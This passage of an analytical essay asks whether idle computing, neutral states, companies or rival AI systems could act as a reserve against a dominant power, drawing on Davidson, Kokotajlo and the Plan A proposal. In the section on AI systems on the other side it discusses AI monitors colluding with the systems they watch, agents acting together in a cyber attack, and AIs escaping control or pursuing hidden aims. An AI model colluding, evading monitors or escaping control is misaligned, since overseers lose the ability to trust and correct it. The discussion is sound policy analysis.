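On Binder's assumptions, robots would replace this reserve quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. It would work as many hours as four people. His model has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. By this measure, the first 20 million could do the work of 80 million people, or about half the American labour force. A state with few people but an automated industry could then outproduce a much more populous one that had not automated.

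If Binder is right about the speed, a human reserve would therefore last about four or five years from the start of full automation, and much longer if growth is slower. The United States took about as long to reach peak munitions output after 1940, so a country that waited until the build-out had begun might finish mobilizing its people just as they stopped being needed.

People would also lose the skills that make them useful. After ten years of automated production, few people might still know how to run a steelworks. In the 1940s, shipyards trained thousands of new welders, but they had experienced shipbuilders to teach the recruits and older yards to copy.

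AI could replace those teachers, as both *AI 2027* and Davidson and Hadshar expect, but workers who needed its instructions could not act independently of whoever controlled it. A foreign supplier could cut off the service, and an enemy could attack the data centres or the phone network. In *AI 2027*, the AI that directs the workers secretly pursues its own aims, and the factories they build for it make people powerless. A country that wanted its people to count as a reserve would need AI systems under its own control, or enough people who could still run its factories without AI.

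## Whether uncommitted AI systems could be a reserve

If robots take over physical work, people and ordinary factories will lose most of their value as a reserve. AI systems might then serve as the reserve, as long as some are still outside the conflict when one side starts to lose.

Three things could serve as a reserve. The first is computing capacity that its owners keep idle or under separate control. The second is a state or company that has advanced AI but has not joined the conflict. The third, if the would-be hegemon is itself an AI, is other AI systems that do not share its aims and might help people resist it.

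None of the writers discussed below compares any of these with the United States in the world wars. They write about economic growth, arms races and the control of AI, so applying their work to outside reserves is an inference.

### Computing capacity

In 1942, car factories needed months to switch to making weapons. A data centre's chips run whatever program the operator loads, so the operator can switch them within hours or days from answering customers' questions to designing weapons, and can copy a trained AI system onto every suitable machine it has. Germany and Japan tried to strike first, but an attacker would have much less time to do so against a reserve that could act within days.

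This speed applies only to work that computers can do by themselves, such as hacking, intelligence, planning and research. Robots and weapons still take time to build. An AI system might design a shell factory in an afternoon, but someone would have to forge the steel and make the explosive.

Very little computing capacity is idle. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of national output, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the output of AI models still appears to be growing much faster than supply. Computing capacity is therefore more like the busy car factories of 1941 than the idle steel furnaces of 1939.

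Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that the leading AI companies use perhaps half of their capacity for research and training. If the rest serves customers, a company that cut them off could double its research capacity overnight. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their capacity for customers, to slow AI progress. Under that rule, cutting off customers would multiply research capacity by five, so the rule would also enlarge the reserve a government could commit in an emergency.

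In May 2025 almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States. A coalition in trouble could therefore hope for a great deal of American help, unless it was opposed to the United States, in which case it would find few large outsiders to turn to. A separate study by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Chinese customers have already reserved much of the computing capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

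Phones and home computers are a poor substitute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and home computers, linked together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which cites this estimate, adds that the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1 per cent of the leading models' scale, even with specialized AI chips.

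### Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest

A state with advanced AI that stays out of a conflict most resembles the United States of 1914 or 1939. It might lose influence by waiting, even if all economies grow at the same rate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers a harsher case, in which larger economies grow faster than smaller ones.

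His reason is that an economy which can build its own workers speeds up as it grows. In his simplest model, growth is proportional to size. An economy that starts with output Y₀ has, after time t,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant. Suppose one economy starts three times as large as another. By the time it has grown two and a half times, the smaller one has grown by only a quarter, and the ratio between them has risen from 3 to 6. When the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by 43 per cent and the ratio is 21. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of any real path, and it assumes a speed-up in growth that many economists doubt.

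Countries that trade with one another grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI might meet this condition. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, and that share cannot rise eightfold, so his figure makes sense only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's. Britain also started from a small base, so the comparison is generous to the United States. The United States and its allies already produce more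 than half of world output, so a bloc could meet this condition more easily than a single country.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Davidson supposes that if the leader suddenly stopped trading, output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere, but the leader would still have more than half of what remained. An economy that doubled every year would soon recover from the loss. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

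Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Copying is easier than inventing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built on American companies' training methods to make its R1 model. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German workers to build new robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build more robots in Germany.

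To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson expects such an effort only if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. The allies might hesitate, because once 51 equal partners have left 49 others behind, any 26 of them could do the same to the other 25. He thinks a shared ideology could overcome that fear.

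This means that a neutral country serving as a reserve is much safer if it keeps trading with the leader than if the leader shuts it out. The argument also favours a neutral that is itself the leader. The United States grew richer by selling to the Allies before 1917. A neutral that led in AI could become stronger than all the countries at war, and others might then need rescuing from it.

Davidson sets military action aside, but a country that saw itself falling behind might attack before the gap widened. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to answer any state's bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. If sabotage is as easy as they think, it would also work against a reserve. Hackers could attack the reserve's data centres from overseas, whereas an ocean protected American factories in the 1940s.

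### Whether a company could do it

A company is more likely than a country to act as a single unit, and it can refuse trades that help its rivals, but it starts with far fewer machines. Davidson values the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of capital would have to double that capital every month for nine months to overtake everyone else.

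He originally bet against this because he expected capital to double in about a year once AI could do all human work. He later judged it more plausible because AI might by then have improved far beyond that level.

A company serving as a reserve also can't choose sides freely, because the government of the country where it has its offices and data centres could forbid it to help or force it to. Davidson expects governments to have strong security reasons for intervening. Before 1917, J.P. Morgan & Co. financed the Allies only as long as Wilson allowed it.

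### Kokotajlo's reply on small leads

Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overestimates the spread of technology, because people can only spy and copy at human speed. If AI systems were advancing a country's technology at a hundred times the normal pace, human engineers elsewhere who bought and took apart one of its products would be copying something long out of date. Leaks would also become rarer, because few people would still know anything worth leaking.

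He concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thinks a lead of some years would definitely be enough, and a lead of some months might be. At a hundred times the normal pace, six months would bring fifty years of progress. He thinks a lead of a few decades in military technology has been enough for a small nation to beat a large one.

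Davidson replied that the followers would have good AI too, which would speed up copying as much as invention. The leader would also need the knowledge and machines of firms such as ASML, and those firms could demand a large share of the gains or wait a few months and deal with a rival. He accepted that a six-month gap might be too wide for Germany to close with second-best AI, but he doubted that factories could multiply fast enough to make the gap permanent.

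Arithmetic supports the doubt. A country with 5 per cent of world output would have to grow nineteenfold to match everyone else. To do so within a six-month lead, it would have to double its output about every six weeks while the others stood still. If its output doubled once a year, as in Binder's estimate, its share would rise to only about 7 per cent in six months. A small lead in AI could still be decisive in software and perhaps in weapons design, but a small country would need much faster industrial growth than Binder expects to become the largest producer.

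### How far behind the near-equals are

An outsider can tip a balance only if its AI is nearly as good as the leader's. The best public evidence of how close outsiders are comes from *open-weight* models, which anyone with suitable chips can download and run. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. The gap averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

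The gap is wider in hacking, which would be one of the first uses of AI in a conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched in October 2026 the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

Some AI systems are therefore nearly as capable as the leading ones. But the measurements compare models that outsiders can test, and a company's unreleased systems may be further ahead. Open-weight models have an advantage as a reserve because no supplier can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own machines. However, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

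A four-month gap also matters more if AI systems take over AI research. At Kokotajlo's hundredfold pace, it would equal 33 years of ordinary progress. He also thinks much Chinese progress comes from American ideas and from *distillation*, which is training one model on another's output. If so, some followers are close behind only because the leaders publish, sell and leak their work, and they might fall back quickly if that stopped.

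### AI systems on the other side

Other AI systems could be the quickest reserve against an AI that was trying to take control, because they would already be running and people would only have to give them access to the right computers. It is much less certain that they would be independent of the AI they were supposed to oppose.

Copies of one model have the same training and so probably the same flaws. If a monitor misses one dangerous action in ten, adding a second with unrelated blind spots would reduce the misses to one in a hundred, but adding one with the same blind spots would catch nothing extra. The monitors might also cooperate with the system they were watching. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents acted together in a cyber attack, so systems that are meant to be separate may still act together.

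Systems from rival companies or countries are probably more independent. Kokotajlo recommends that independently trained AIs monitor one another while teams of testers keep trying to defeat the arrangement. But distillation and training on the same public text make models from different companies more alike. An open-weight model that learned from the leading model's output might be nearly as capable because it was a partial copy.

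Even independent systems might not side with people. The United States had its own reasons for not wanting one power to control Europe. An AI with its own aims might likewise fear a stronger rival, but it could also make a deal with that rival. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's latest proposal, expects that whoever holds the real power would bargain among themselves and leave everyone else with nothing.

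To prevent that, people would have to offer the uncommitted AI more than the rival AI could, and it would have to believe them. The AI Futures Project plans to trade with any AI that escapes human control instead of treating it purely as an enemy. But a system that people have already tested and can still shut down is safer to rely on than one they hope to win over during a crisis.

### Plan A and shared control of chips

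The AI Futures Project would put computing capacity under joint control before any crisis. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly everything, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how the joint control would work. Its author co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of *AI 2040*.

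1. *New chips.* Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The two governments would let them supply only licensed customers and would send inspectors to check.
2. *Existing chips.* Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help to trace others. The group thinks the two countries could find 98.5 per cent.
3. *Use.* The owners would move the chips to data centres that the other country could audit.

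The group estimates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A would also limit how fast economies grow. Without that limit, if American output grew by 150 per cent a year and Chinese output by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years.

Under Plan A the two countries stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI but keep making chips. Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that these chips would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing capacity makes an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway improvement of AI by AI, about five times faster. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

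| Year the deal breaks down | Computing capacity (2030 = 1) | Speed (2030 = 1) | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | Less than a day |

By 2040, an outside reserve that could commit itself within a week would be too late. It would be faster than the factories of the 1940s, but the attacker would have sped up even more.

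Plan A's safeguard is that the United States and China could each destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the other. The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in one such as Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

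Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat to destroy the other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works when neither side fires, but if the United States broke this deal, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return. To stop the Americans from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and by then these would make up most of the economy. He would rather stop adding chips at first and let software improve slowly, since governments could allow more chips later but would be unlikely to agree to destroy them.

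*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI chips might threaten destruction for an unrelated purpose. China might not want the deal, because it already leads in batteries, robots and electricity and may not think it is losing. The critique also warns that governments could read most of what people ask AI systems.

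Kokotajlo answered that a loose agreement is better than none, and that whichever country falls behind will have more reason to want one. In the July interview he also said that companies would publish their research activity as it happened, so that violations would be discovered quickly. Other critics reject the plan's premise that superintelligence is coming soon. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi writes that anyone who doubts this premise should oppose the plan outright, though he thinks such doubts are mistaken. The policy researcher Séb Krier objects that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this the exact opposite of the truth. The plan's authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

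Under Plan A, countries would keep some chips in "cold storage", where they would not be subject to the mutual threat of destruction. This is the closest thing to a reserve in these proposals, and Davidson specifies what share of chips would be stored.

| Share of computing capacity (%) | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capacity in 2040 | 35 | 20 | 45 |
| Cold storage | 80 | 8 | 12 |

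The United States, one of the two most likely opponents, would own most of the stored chips, so they would be a national reserve for it and little help to anyone who needed protection from it. If both sides destroyed the chips that weren't stored, China's capacity would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, which gives China another reason not to carry out its threat.

The 45 per cent in other countries looks more like an outside reserve, because those countries together would have more capacity than either the United States or China. But they would have to agree on when to act and whom to help. Davidson worries that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within reach of China but not of the United States, and Europe and China could instead start an intelligence explosion together that the United States could not stop.
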